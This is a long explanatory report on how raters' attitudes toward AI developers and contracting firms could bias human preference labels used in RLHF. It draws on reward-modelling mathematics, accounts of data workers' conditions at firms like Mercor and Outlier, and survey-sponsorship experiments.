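# Rater Attitudes Toward AI Developers as a Hidden Confound in Human Feedback Data

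## What a preference label is meant to measure

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its responses. A rater (many papers write "annotator" or "labeler") reads a question and two responses and marks the better one. That mark is a preference label. The developer, meaning the company that trains the model, collects many such labels and usually hires the raters through a contracting firm.

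The people who judge a model have a working relationship, often an indirect one, with the company that made it. They may admire that company, distrust it, worry about losing their place on its project, or not know which company it is. If any of this changes which response a rater chooses, the label measures something besides the quality of the response, and the developer trains the model on that as well.

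### From a label to a trained model

The best-known early case is InstructGPT, which OpenAI made by training its GPT-3 model on human feedback. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how about 40 contractors first wrote sample answers for the model to imitate. The contractors then ranked several outputs for the same prompt from best to worst, across about 33,000 prompts.

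*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's feedback on many models. Someone asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and suggested checking a current source. The rater preferred the second answer, presumably because it was correct. But it was also longer and more cautious, and the label doesn't show which of these qualities influenced the choice.

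In the second step the developer trains a reward model to predict the raters' choices. This is usually a language model whose last layer now puts out a single number, the score r. A formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 links scores to choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

If response A has a score of 2 and response B a score of 1, the difference is 1. Since σ(1) is about 0.73, the reward model predicts that raters will pick A about 73 times in 100. The prediction is 50 if the scores are equal and about 95 if the gap is 3. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty is about 0.31 if a rater picks A and −ln(0.27), or about 1.31, if the rater picks B. When the rater picks B, training raises B's score and lowers A's.

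The formula depends only on the difference between scores, as Liu and colleagues stress. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same 73 percent, and an attitude that raised both responses' scores equally would cancel out. The standard formula also has no term for the rater and treats all raters as if they chose in the same way. If a rater's mood or loyalty decides a comparison, the reward model can therefore only attribute the result to something in the two texts.

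In the third step, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more probable. A penalty keeps the language model from drifting too far from its starting point, because unrestrained training on an imperfect score would exploit the score's flaws. Raters' habits can still affect the model's responses. InstructGPT sometimes hedged on simple questions, and Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this was partly because they had told raters to reward humility about what one knows, and the reward model had learned this preference from the raters' labels. They did not test this explanation experimentally, but raters' attitudes toward the developer would have to affect the model in the same way.

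*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, a method that needs no separate reward model. DPO adjusts the language model itself so that, relative to the starting model, the preferred response becomes more probable and the rejected one less probable. It still relies on the Bradley–Terry formula, so anything that affects the labels can also affect the model.

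*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes RLHF in production as an ongoing process in which developers keep updating the preference data and the reward models. Developers also increasingly train models on rewards that a program can check, such as whether a sum is correct, and on the judgments of other AI models. But human preference labels remain central to safety training, personalization and evaluation, according to Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) in *Position*. Raters in these areas have few facts to guide their judgments.

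### The company, the contractor and what the rater knows

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes labels that extend the developer's judgment to new cases, labels that give independent evidence about something, and labels through which raters decide, on the public's behalf, how a model should behave. A rater's opinion of the company should not affect the first two kinds. One could argue that it belongs in the third, since members of the public are entitled to distrust a company, but even then raters are still being asked which response is better.

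Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI wrote that the preferences they trained on were influenced by the instructions labelers received, by the fact that this was a paid job, and by "who they received them from". They did not measure the size of that last influence. Measuring it would require separating three things that are easily confused.

Attitude toward the developer is what a rater thinks and feels about the company whose model the labels will train. Attitude toward the contracting firm is what the rater thinks and feels about the company that recruits, manages and pays them. Sponsor awareness is the rater's knowledge or guess about who commissioned the work, rather than an attitude.

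Suppose a rater named Ines uses a chatbot at home from a company called Norvane, and she likes both the product and the company. She resents the contracting firm that pays her, which has cut her rate twice since the spring and answers her complaints with form letters. Her current project has a code name, and nobody has told her that the client is Norvane.

Suppose that the quality of Ines's labels drops. She resents her employer but not the AI developer, so if a survey asked how she feels about "the company you work for", an analyst might mistake her negative answer for hostility to the developer and blame that for the drop. Her resentment gives her a reason to hurry, which would make her labels noisier without favoring any developer's model. Her liking for Norvane can't favor its model while she doesn't know who is paying or which responses come from that model. If a colleague then mentions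 the client's name in a group chat, her sponsor awareness changes while both attitudes stay the same, and her liking for Norvane may begin to affect her labels. A wrong guess about the client also counts as sponsor awareness, because it can affect her labels just as a correct one can.

Ines is made up, but research on agency work suggests that split feelings like hers are common enough. In *HR attributions and the dual commitment of temporary agency workers and outsourced workers*, Fontinha, Koene and colleagues describe such workers as having two employment relationships at once, one with the contractor and one with the client. Suckow, in *The effects of dual employment on temporary employees*, asked temporary staff about each relationship separately and found that they distinguished between the two. In *Dual commitment profiles and job satisfaction among temporary agency workers*, Moschera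 (2021) sorted 7,225 agency workers by their attachment to each side and found five profiles. Two were lopsided, one towards the client and one towards the agency, and the group that leaned towards the client was the more satisfied of the two with its work.

The two attitudes are not independent, though. In *Temporary and permanent agency workers*, Cicellin, Tomo and colleagues (2022) studied 8,283 agency workers in Italy. They found that workers' attachment to the agency rose with the agency's support, that their attachment to the client rose with the client's support, and that the two attachments were related. So a rater whom the contracting firm treats badly may well think less of the developer too. None of the people in these studies were rating AI models, and an agency worker normally knows who the client is, while a rater may not know who the developer is. The studies make it reasonable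 to measure the two attitudes separately, but they don't show how often raters resemble Ines.

### Random error, taste and confounds

A label can be wrong, or merely personal, without any help from feelings about a company. The distinctions matter because the remedies differ.

Random error is variation with no consistent direction. For example, a tired rater might misread a response or click the wrong button, and would choose differently the next day. Ghafouri and colleagues found a PRISM participant who scored the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a stock greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. These differences seem unlikely to reflect a preference. If such errors have no consistent direction, collecting more labels will average them out.

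Averaging ratings doesn't always remove the errors of inconsistent raters, because those errors can lean in one direction. In the PluriHarms dataset, where people rated how harmful a prompt was, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on a 100-point scale than the more consistent half. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict flipped for 18.6 percent of prompts.

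Raters can also disagree because their tastes legitimately differ. One rater likes a two-line answer to a cooking question and another wants the reasons, and neither has made a mistake. Collecting more labels won't remove this disagreement, and the average may please nobody. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) gives the example of two people who like their coffee at different temperatures. If we merge their choices without recording who made which, and fit a model that assumes a single person, the model recommends lukewarm coffee, which both dislike.

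A confound is an outside influence on the labels that correlates with some feature of the responses, so the reward model scores that feature as if it made responses better. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) addresses the familiar example of length. Raters tend to prefer longer responses, and a reward model can learn to reward length instead of substance.

The same example works with a company in place of length. Suppose raters compare responses from Norvane's model with responses from a rival's, can often tell which is which, and like Norvane. Norvane's model uses bullet points in 8 responses out of 10, and the rival's in 2 out of 10. In pairs where only one response has bullet points, that response is Norvane's about 94 percent of the time. If the raters have no opinion on bullet points but goodwill leads them to choose Norvane's response 60 percent of the time, the bulleted response will win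 about 59 percent of those pairs. Because the reward model is trained on text and labels, it will learn to give credit to bullet points.

The numbers in this example are invented, and it depends on two conditions that may not hold in practice. The raters must share the attitude, at least on balance, and they must have some cue about which developer's model produced each response. Without such a cue, they can't favor a developer's responses out of goodwill, and any effect the goodwill has on their work will look like random error.

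Researchers use the word "confound" more loosely than this. In the coffee example, the rater's identity is called a "confounding factor", although the example is about taste. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) uses the term more carefully. In its example, medical experts ask about niche topics, get responses full of jargon, and like jargon more than other people do. Expertise is a confound here because it affects both which responses a person sees and how that person judges them. If the developer assigns prompts at random, expertise no longer affects which responses people see, and only a difference of taste remains between experts and everybody else.

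Random prompts would not fix the problem in the Norvane case, because it comes from the link between the maker and the style, which remains however the developer assigns the pairs.

### Why the confound is hidden

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) define hidden context as any information that affects the labels but that the reward model does not receive as input. It could be the day of the week, or the rater's identity, since developers usually pool many people's labels anonymously. A rater's opinion of the developer also fits this definition.

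Raters' attitudes toward the developer are harder to detect than most other influences on their labels. Some datasets record raters' age or nationality, so analysts can sometimes check whether these affected the labels. Datasets rarely record what raters think of the developer, or whether they know who the developer is. Often analysts can't even check how consistent a rater was. Ghafouri and colleagues chose their two datasets because the same person had rated similar items more than once, and they note that more widely used datasets lack the repeated items and timing data needed for such a check. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues reported that raters agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time, and that most comparisons were labeled by only one contractor each because of cost. With one label per comparison, analysts can't tell whether a given choice reflects a mistake, a personal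 preference or a bias.

In *Lecture 8* of his RLHF course, Lambert calls the collection of preference data the part of modern post-training that is most opaque to outsiders. Labs normally don't release their instructions to raters, contracts often restrict what a buyer may release, and very few open models come with their human preference data and an account of how it was gathered. Lambert's list of open questions includes whether labels that people make at work carry over to the people who use the product, and whether paid raters differ from volunteers.

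*Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation*, a 2026 review, recommends sensitivity analysis for situations like this. The analysis estimates how strong an unrecorded influence would have to be to change the conclusion. It is useful when the influence can't be observed, but it doesn't establish that the influence exists.

No published study appears to have measured what raters think of a named developer and compared the answers with their labels. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar wrote in 2025 that, to their knowledge, no earlier work on preference learning had dealt even with the broader problem of confounding from individual users' traits. The argument therefore has to rely on indirect evidence. This includes experiments on how people answer a survey when they know who paid for it, experiments that put different names on the same text, studies of pay and insecurity among people who label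 data, and calculations of how a small shared bias in the labels affects a reward model. Most of the people in those experiments were not raters, and hardly any were judging a model for the company that built it.

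## Who labels the data and what they know about the developer

In 2026, the contracting firm between raters and the developer usually tries to keep the developer's name from the raters, but doesn't always succeed.

### From the developer to the rater

Developers once hired raters more directly. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers describe their training methods, reports that for a 2022 project, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic mainly hired US workers through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. They picked the most prolific workers, without filtering them by any direct measure of label quality, and later hired others on the freelance site Upwork. For Claude 3, in 2024, Anthropic said that several "data work platforms" engaged and managed the people who compared its models' outputs. It made a similar statement about Claude 4 in 2025.

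Those platforms are contracting firms. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 among the middlemen that supply professionals to developers such as OpenAI and Meta. Mercor says that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*, by the European privacy group noyb, says that Outlier, which belongs to Scale AI, has more than 900,000 freelancers. Only about half a dozen AI companies buy this kind of data in bulk, through contracts worth tens of millions of dollars.

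For an article in 2026, the journalist Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 people who do this work. Most asked for pseudonyms because they feared retaliation. One of them, Katya, had moved from freelance journalism into content marketing, where AI took over much of the work. A LinkedIn post from a company called Crossing Hurdles promised copywriting jobs from $45 an hour. She followed the link, which led to Mercor, and closed the page. A few weeks later, still unemployed, she sat for an on-camera interview with software called Melvin. Mercor offered her a job on condition that she sign a contract, submit to a background check and install monitoring software, and she signed at once.

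Mercor hired and paid Katya, but the work was for a client. Dzieza describes a common cycle. A developer finds that its model is weak at chemistry, for example, and orders data from a contracting firm, which recruits chemists. After they produce a batch, work stops while the developer tests how the data affects the model. The developer may then ask for slightly different data, request only organic chemists, or switch to another firm. If the new instructions make each task take longer than the contracting firm assumed when it set its price, the firm cuts pay or tells workers to hurry.

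The developer decides what data it wants, and the contracting firm's managers explain this to the raters with varying skill. Chris, a former reality television writer, said that a careful request for guidance could be answered with a picture of a corgi rolling its eyes and the words "Use your judgment".

The contracting firm also decides who stays. Mercor's managers threatened to "offboard" people who worked too slowly. Workers on DataAnnotation, which Surge runs, sometimes log in to find an empty task list and no explanation, which they call "the dash of death". *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) describes an Outlier notice under which automated screen monitoring can lead to a suspended account or withheld pay, in severe cases after a single screenshot. When the developer ends a project, everyone on it loses the work.

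Raters mostly experience a developer's decisions as the contracting firm's actions. A senior employee of a major data company told Dzieza that developers withhold information from the contracting firms, which in turn withhold it from their workers. If a developer changes its order and the contracting firm responds by cutting pay rates, raters see only the firm's decision. They may well resent the firm for a cut that the developer partly caused, which is another reason to ask them about the two companies separately.

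### What raters hear about the client

Katya's managers never told her whose model she was training and referred only to "the client". According to Dzieza, this is standard practice, as are code names for projects. Workers who find out who the customer is are not allowed to tell anyone, including colleagues on the same project. One Mercor agreement let people describe their work only in general terms, such as improving models "for a top AI lab". Some workers are so afraid of breaking these rules that they invent a second code name for public forums, such as "Poe" for a project named "Raven".

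Contracting firms have ways to enforce secrecy about their clients. Popular AI reports that Scale AI gives client confidentiality as one of its reasons for monitoring workers.

Some data workers do know who the client is. Lindsay, a graphic designer, joined a Mercor project for Meta that had about 5,000 people tagging the contents of Instagram videos. Kirn Gill II, whose account opens *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, is a search quality rater for Google products. Neither job consists of choosing the better of two chatbot responses, and the two cases don't show how often people who produce preference labels know who the client is.

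Raters who haven't heard the developer's name may be able to work it out:

- The material can point to the client. Anyone who spends the day on Instagram videos will think of Meta. Written instructions might mention a developer's products or repeat its published rules for how the model should behave.
- If raters work in the developer's own software, a logo, a web address or an error message may contain its name.
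- A response may name the model or its maker. It may also name the wrong one, because language models learn from text that includes other models' answers.
- Workers talk to each other. Mercor representatives deleted complaints from the company's forum on Reddit, so workers set up two forums of their own. A contract can forbid people to name the client there, but it can't easily stop them from hinting.
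- The customers of contracting firms are partly public knowledge. noyb names Meta, OpenAI, xAI, Google and Anthropic as Scale AI's best-known customers, and links to an *Inc.* article about a leaked Scale database with details of projects for three of them.

There seem to be no published figures on how often any of this happens, and the points about software and self-naming are guesses based on how the work is set up.

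There are about half a dozen big buyers, so a rater who guessed blindly would name the right one perhaps one time in six. One good clue could improve those odds a lot, but clues can also mislead. Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026) cites Reuters as reporting that Meta owns 49 percent of Scale AI. A rater on Outlier who has read this might assume that Meta is the client while ranking responses for Google.

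### How workers feel about the companies

Most of what outsiders know about raters' feelings comes from unions, campaigners and journalists. Workers with a grievance have more reason to talk to these groups than satisfied workers do, though fear of retaliation must also keep some unhappy workers quiet. The accounts are good evidence that certain feelings exist, but not of how common they are. They also don't include the workers' labels, so nobody can use them to check whether angry raters labeled differently from contented ones.

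The Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15 people in depth. The median wage was $15 an hour and the median paid workweek was 29 hours, which works out to about $22,600 a year. Of those surveyed, 86 percent worried about meeting their financial obligations and 25 percent relied on public assistance. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30 percent said they were paid for time without tasks. In addition, 87 percent said they regularly got tasks they had too little training for.

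These figures describe working conditions, but a few others come closer to attitudes. Fifty-two percent believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, and 36 percent believed they were training it to replace their own. Seventy-four percent were concerned about disinformation and 54 percent about surveillance. But a person can hold all of these beliefs about AI in general and still prefer one developer to another, and it is this preference that would bias a comparison between their models.

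If the 160 workers were a random sample, the 52 percent would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. That margin doesn't account for who chooses to answer a union's survey, which could matter more. The survey also covers only one country. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that Filipino and Bangladeshi workers made up half of OpenAI's annotators.

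European workers on Outlier describe similar conditions. In October 2026 the research group DiPLab and the technical collective Reversing.Works published a report based on 35 interviews, which Laura Carrer summarizes for the Italian outlet IrpiMedia in *Sfruttati e sorvegliati* (2026). Most interviewees had university degrees. They earned about €1,200 a month on average, roughly 30 percent less than the local cost of living. Outlier releases tasks in batches that several workers can see at once, and the first to click on a task gets it. Waiting is unpaid. Interviewees said they usually had around 20 minutes to finish a task and their pay halved if they ran over. A former worker, under the pseudonym Clara, told Carrer she rushed from one task to the next because otherwise others would take the work.

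On October 27, 2026, noyb and its partners filed five complaints against Scale AI under European data protection law, two in Austria and one each in France, Italy and the Netherlands. The main allegations, according to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026), are that third-party software tracks people while they work on Outlier, that Scale makes workers prove their identity repeatedly, and that some workers who asked for their personal data got no answer. The French complaint alleges that one tool logged cursor movements and keyboard input. Bot Mutiny reports that, according to DiPLab, someone with the resulting file could replay a work session as a video.

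Scale responded the next day, calling the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate" and saying that it discloses its practices and that contributors consent to them. It said the practices are meant to check identities, prevent fraud, protect confidential projects and pay people accurately, and that contributors themselves switch on the tool that records their screens. However, Popular AI found that Scale's own notice on screen monitoring gives the company's "legitimate interests" as the legal basis, rather than consent. Workers who refuse the monitoring can stay on Outlier but can't do paid sessions on projects that require it. By early November no regulator had established any wrongdoing.

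Even if every allegation is true, the complaints concern a contracting firm's treatment of its workers and don't show what those workers think of OpenAI or Google. However, Carrer writes that the researchers found Outlier's tracking software sending data to outside companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. A worker who read that might come to resent either developer without knowing whether it was the client.

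Professionals who train AI to do their own work have a more direct reason for such resentment. Dzieza writes that each of these jobs lasts only until machines can imitate it. A documentary maker told a colleague, "I'm being handed a shovel and told to dig my own grave." Lindsay had lost 85 percent of her design work in a year and blamed generative AI. She told Dzieza that she hated the technology and signed up because she had to pay her rent. Chris lost a recurring television job and later learned that the company was drafting new episodes with ChatGPT. He then took an offer through Mercor to write a science fiction screenplay for a major AI company.

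Katya's case is the closest of these to the problem in this report. She blamed ChatGPT for the loss of her job, then took work from Mercor, which has had OpenAI as a client. Her managers wouldn't tell her who the work was for, so she had a reason to resent OpenAI and may have been working for it without knowing. Her first project, though, was writing prompts, ideal answers and grading criteria. On her second, she judged conversations between chatbots and users, but Dzieza reports no sign that her feelings about ChatGPT affected her judgments.

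Other workers have milder or more mixed feelings. A video editor who had spent six months captioning and rating clips for Mercor told the *Wall Street Journal*, in an interview quoted by Futurism, that she joked to friends that she was training AI to take her job. A journalist told the Reuters Institute, for *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them*, that annotation work for Invisible Technologies had given her an existential crisis. She stayed because she had bills to pay. Oskarina Fuentes, a data worker from Venezuela, told AFP that people like her are "like ghosts", but she also spoke of contributing to society's technological progress. A survey that measured only job satisfaction would miss most of these feelings.

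Some raters like the work. Katya enjoyed her first project, found the models fun to play with and thought the pay was very good. People who joined Mercor in 2025 told Dzieza that it paid better than its rivals and had human supervisors who would answer questions. One playwright was making $10,000 a month. Bianet reports that specialists earn $150 an hour or more, and $150 is ten times the median in the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity.

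Others are drawn by the flexible hours. AWU-CWA and TechEquity also report that workers value flexible and accessible work, and Carrer found that the promise of flexible, remote work was the main draw for students and doctoral candidates. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes John, a man in Brighton who was about to start a PhD in literature and wanted extra income when he saw an advertisement for Outlier. Someone who wants a side income can cope with a week without work more easily than someone who depends on the work for rent.

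Satisfaction can also fade quickly. Mercor canceled Katya's first project within about a week, and a later one was nearly identical but harder and paid $8 an hour less. Lindsay's Meta project ended early, and Mercor offered thousands of people the same work under a new name at $16 an hour instead of $21. Nearly every Mercor worker Dzieza spoke with said demands rose and pay fell as projects went on. Surveying raters at the start of a project could therefore give a poor picture of their attitudes three months later, when they are still labeling.

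Mercor's spokesperson, Heidi Hagberg, replied that the work is contracted for particular projects, which can pause or end at any time as clients' needs change. Hagberg said many of the complaints came from people who had expected something like a full-time job. Within six months, workers filed three class-action lawsuits that accuse Mercor of treating employees as independent contractors, and Scale AI is settling a similar suit.

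### Users as raters

Developers also collect preferences from their own users, who weren't recruited by a contracting firm and can't lose a job over their answers. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes companies asking users to choose between two responses and training a reward model on the choices. Anyone who answers such a question inside ChatGPT knows that OpenAI makes the product.

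Users may also think better of the developer than contract raters do, because most of them chose the product and those who come to dislike the company can stop using it. No study seems to have tested this by comparing the two groups' attitudes. It may not hold, because some people use a chatbot only because their employer bought it, and annoyed users may be more eager than contented ones to give feedback. The two groups also overlap, since a contract rater can use the same company's chatbot at home, as the imaginary Ines does.

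Even if users do feel more goodwill, it might have little effect on side-by-side comparisons, because both responses usually come from the same company and the goodwill would mostly cancel out. It could matter if users recognize one response as the product's familiar style and prefer it out of loyalty or habit.

Thumbs-up ratings of single responses are more vulnerable to bias from rater attitudes. Suppose a product's enthusiasts approve 90 percent of the responses they get and everyone else approves 70 percent, whatever the subject. If enthusiasts ask 60 percent of the programming questions but only 20 percent of the cooking questions, programming responses will get 82 percent approval and cooking responses 74 percent, even if they are equally good. A model trained on these ratings may learn to associate code blocks with approval, even though the difference came from the larger share of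 enthusiasts. Comparing responses to the same question would remove much of this error.

A developer could compare users' labels with those of contract raters, but it couldn't attribute any difference to goodwill alone, because users also choose their own questions, aren't paid for their labels and can ignore requests for feedback.

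## How knowing the sponsor changes answers in surveys

Survey researchers have studied a similar problem since the 1970s. Respondents often learn who commissioned a survey before they answer it, and researchers can randomly vary the sponsor they name to see whether it changes the results. A respondent's task is similar to a rater's, since both read something on a screen and choose from the answers offered, for somebody else's purposes.

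### Who takes part and what they answer

A sponsor's name can change who agrees to take part (selection) and what the same person answers (measurement). Suppose Norvane, a fictional developer, recruits raters under its own name from a population in which half the people like the company. If 60 percent of those who like it and 40 percent of the others accept, people who like Norvane will make up 60 percent of the raters, even though nobody has changed an answer. Changing what raters see on their screens can't undo this. A measurement effect would occur if a rater picked Norvane's response when the name was visible but a rival's response when it was hidden.

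The best evidence on participation comes from *Methods to increase response to postal and electronic questionnaires* (Edwards, Roberts and colleagues, 2023), a systematic Cochrane review that pooled 758 randomized trials. In 14 of them, with 21,628 people, the odds of returning a postal questionnaire were 1.32 times as high if it came from a university. If half of the people would otherwise have replied, 57 percent would reply with a university sponsor. For online questionnaires the odds were 0.84 times as high, or 46 percent instead of 50, but this rests on two trials and the confidence interval (0.69 to 1.01) just includes no effect. Cash had a larger effect than university sponsorship on postal questionnaires, multiplying the odds by 1.86, which would raise 50 percent to 65.

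Making a sponsor more prominent has had small and mixed effects. *The impact of academic sponsorship on Web survey dropout and item non-response* reports an experiment with 498 people in which prominent university branding didn't change the dropout rate but led people to skip more questions. A follow-up with 159 people found no effect on dropout or skipped questions. *Sponsor Prominence and Responses Patterns to an Online Survey*, a university campus study by Boulianne, Klofstad and Basson, found that prominence didn't change how many people responded but changed how many broke off partway.

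These trials measure how many people respond, but a sponsor could change who responds without changing that number. *The Presentation of a Web Survey, Nonresponse and Measurement Error* (Tourangeau, Groves and colleagues, 2009) describes an earlier experiment that shows how this might happen with a survey's topic. Researchers mailed World Wildlife Fund contributors a questionnaire presented as being about either birds or the design of indoor shopping malls. Those who replied to the bird version were much more likely to report recent bird-watching. Presumably bird-watchers were keener to answer that version, though the picture of a bird on its cover may also have reminded people of outings they would have forgotten. The link weakened when the envelope contained two dollars.

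Raters get paid for all their work, so the same may be true of them. Lindsay, for example, hated generative AI but signed up to pay her rent. Code names also keep raters from choosing projects by client. People's feelings about AI companies in general could still affect who signs up, because anyone who joins Mercor or Outlier knows roughly what kind of customer the work is for.

### Three ways a sponsor's name can change an answer

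In *What is Sexual Harassment?*, Galesic and Tourangeau (2007) tested whether a survey's stated sponsor affects how people answer. They told some respondents to a web survey that it came from Women Against Sexual Harassment, a feminist organization, and titled it "Sexual Harassment Survey". They told the others that it came from the Work Environment Institute, a neutral research group, and titled it "Work Atmosphere Study".

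Everyone then answered the same questions about a list of situations at work, ranging from a co-worker emailing someone a picture of a nude person to a co-worker failing to share important information. For each situation, they said how often they came across it, how much it would bother them, and how likely it was to be sexual harassment. The two groups' answers differed significantly, in three ways that each fit a different explanation.

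Respondents may try to be helpful by giving the information that seems relevant. Those who thought the survey was about harassment reported fewer of the situations unrelated to harassment, perhaps because they thought these were irrelevant. An experiment by Norenzayan and Schwarz (1999) shows the same tendency. Students explained the motives of mass murderers on a questionnaire with the letterhead of either an "Institute of Personality Research" or an "Institute of Social Research". They wrote about the murderers' personalities when given the first letterhead and about the murderers' circumstances when given the second.

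People also use the sponsor's name to work out what a vague question means. In the harassment survey, respondents who saw the feminist organization's name rated every situation, including the fairly innocuous ones, as more likely to be harassment, and said most of the situations would bother them more. Knowing the sponsor can also lead people to read a question more narrowly. Tourangeau and colleagues mention an argument that the official look of the US government's crime survey leads people to leave out date rape and domestic violence, because these don't match their idea of a crime the government would ask about.

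The third explanation is memory. Respondents reported the clear cases of harassment more often when the survey was about harassment, possibly because the heading helped them recall such cases.

The experiment changed the sponsor and the title together, so it can't isolate the effect of the organization's name. The title "Sexual Harassment Survey" might have produced most of the difference under any sponsor.

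Memory should affect ratings least, since raters have both responses in front of them. Interpretation probably matters most, because raters often have to judge whether a response is "helpful" or "harmful", and both words are vague. A rater who believes the client is a company known for its caution might mark a borderline medical answer as harmful but accept the same answer for a different client. This could happen even if the rater neither likes nor dislikes either company. If the rater guesses the client wrong, the standards they attribute to one company would affect another company's data.

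### When respondents like the sponsor

In a 2007 experiment, Tourangeau and colleagues measured people's attitudes toward the sponsors beforehand. This makes the design the closest in this literature to what a study of raters would need.

In a web survey conducted in the name of the University of Michigan, researchers asked 3,000 members of two commercial panels about gun control and other topics. They also had them rate twelve organizations for trustworthiness and the value of their work. Three of the organizations were invented: the National Coalition of Gun Owners, the National Coalition for Victims of Gun Violence, and the National Center for the Study of Crime, which was meant to sound neutral. A month later, the same people received a seemingly unrelated survey that repeated some of the gun control questions. The researchers randomly chose which of the three invented groups to name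 as its sponsor.

The sponsor's name made almost no difference to who took part. Between 66 and 68 percent of people completed the second survey under each sponsor, and those who liked their assigned sponsor weren't significantly more likely to complete it.

The researchers counted how many of each person's answers had moved in a pro-gun direction since the first survey. Among people who thought the gun owners' group was the sponsor, the quarter who liked it least averaged 1.11 such changes, and the quarter who liked it most averaged 1.50. The two middle quarters averaged 1.30 and 1.45. The researchers concluded that respondents were probably trying to help a sponsor they sympathized with.

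Averaged over all four groups, though, the figure is about 1.34 for the gun owners' coalition and 1.33 for the neutral center. Naming the gun owners made admirers' answers a little more pro-gun and critics' answers a little less so, and the two effects nearly canceled out. Anyone looking only at the average would have concluded that the sponsor's name had no effect. If raters are similarly divided over a developer, its name could change many individual labels but hardly affect the overall result. If most raters like the developer, the changes would go mostly in one direction and shift the overall result.

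There are reasons to be cautious about this result. The gap between the friendliest and most hostile quarters of respondents is about 0.4 of one answer. Liking the victims' group produced no matching shift towards gun control. The researchers also grouped people by how much they liked their assigned sponsor, so the comparison doesn't show how people who like the gun owners' group would have answered under the neutral sponsor. Some of the trend might reflect existing differences between people who like a gun owners' group and people who don't.

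The experiment also measured carelessness. People who liked their sponsor were less likely to give the same answer to every question in a block, but they didn't differ significantly from others in how often they skipped questions, rushed, or failed a simple attention check. People with strong positive or negative feelings gave fewer inconsistent answers across the two surveys than people in the middle. So people who dislike a sponsor may put in slightly less effort, which would add noise to their labels, but the evidence is mixed.

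### Why other experiments find so little

*The Impact of Partisan Sponsorship on Political Surveys* (Tourangeau, Presser and Sun, 2014) tested whether political parties can shift answers about elections, much as sponsors with a cause may shift answers about guns. Its three experiments found only minor effects, although Tourangeau, Presser and Sun had expected dramatic ones.

Other studies report similarly small effects or none. According to a summary on the textbook site PoliSciData, Kern, Crabtree and Pietryka (2022), in *Sponsorship Effects in Online Surveys*, found slightly more favorable answers towards partisan sponsors, mostly among politically engaged students, and no major shift on highly sensitive subjects. The summary gives no effect sizes, so this is weak evidence. Leeper and Thorson (2019), in *Should We Worry About Sponsorship-Induced Bias in Online Political Science Surveys?*,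 compared a university with a marketing firm as sponsor. They found no effect on careless answering, attempts to please the researcher, or answers that make the respondent look good, regardless of how much experience people had with online surveys.

The ambiguity of the question and whether the sponsor has a visible stake in the answer could explain most of this pattern. It is often unclear whether something counts as harassment, and the sponsor's name helps people decide. A voter who has already chosen a candidate doesn't need a sponsor to interpret the question. A gun owners' coalition obviously prefers one result, while it's hard to guess what a university or a marketing firm would like to hear about politics.

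Nobody seems to have varied both of these in one experiment, so the explanation is an untested interpretation of the pattern. Tourangeau and colleagues offer another possible explanation for their own flat response rates. Panel members receive one or two survey invitations a week, sometimes more, from the panel company, and may stop noticing who the sponsor is.

Preference labels are highly ambiguous, at least when two responses are about equally good. The sponsor's stake is harder to judge. The developer has an interest in its model, but a rater who wants to help may not know which label would do so, whereas members of a gun owners' fan club knew which answers would help. If both responses come from the developer's own models, the most useful label is an honest one, and goodwill gives raters a reason to concentrate. If one response comes from a rival, some raters might think that the developer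 wants to win, and others that it wants to learn where it loses.

### Guessing what the researcher wants

Trying to please a sponsor is a type of demand effect, in which participants guess what result the researcher hopes for and then supply it. Two large projects have tried to produce demand effects on purpose, and their results seem at first to conflict.

Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five well-known political science experiments in surveys with more than 12,000 respondents. In one of them, people chose between two news items, each with a randomly assigned headline and source, such as Fox News or MSNBC. Partisans tend to pick the source that is friendly to their party. The researchers told some people in advance that they expected this, told others that they expected the opposite, and told the rest nothing. They then calculated

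D = (T₁ − C₁) − (T₀ − C₀)

where T and C are the average answers in the two versions of an experiment (here, a friendly source and another source), 1 marks people who knew the hypothesis, and 0 marks people who didn't. If people who know the hypothesis try to confirm it, D is above zero.

Telling participants the hypothesis did not reliably lead them to confirm it. This was also true in the news experiment, which is the most relevant to raters because they too choose the better of two texts. But many participants who were told the hypothesis had not taken it in. Without being told, 33 percent could pick the right hypothesis from a list, and stating it explicitly raised that share by 14 to 19 percentage points in the first survey.

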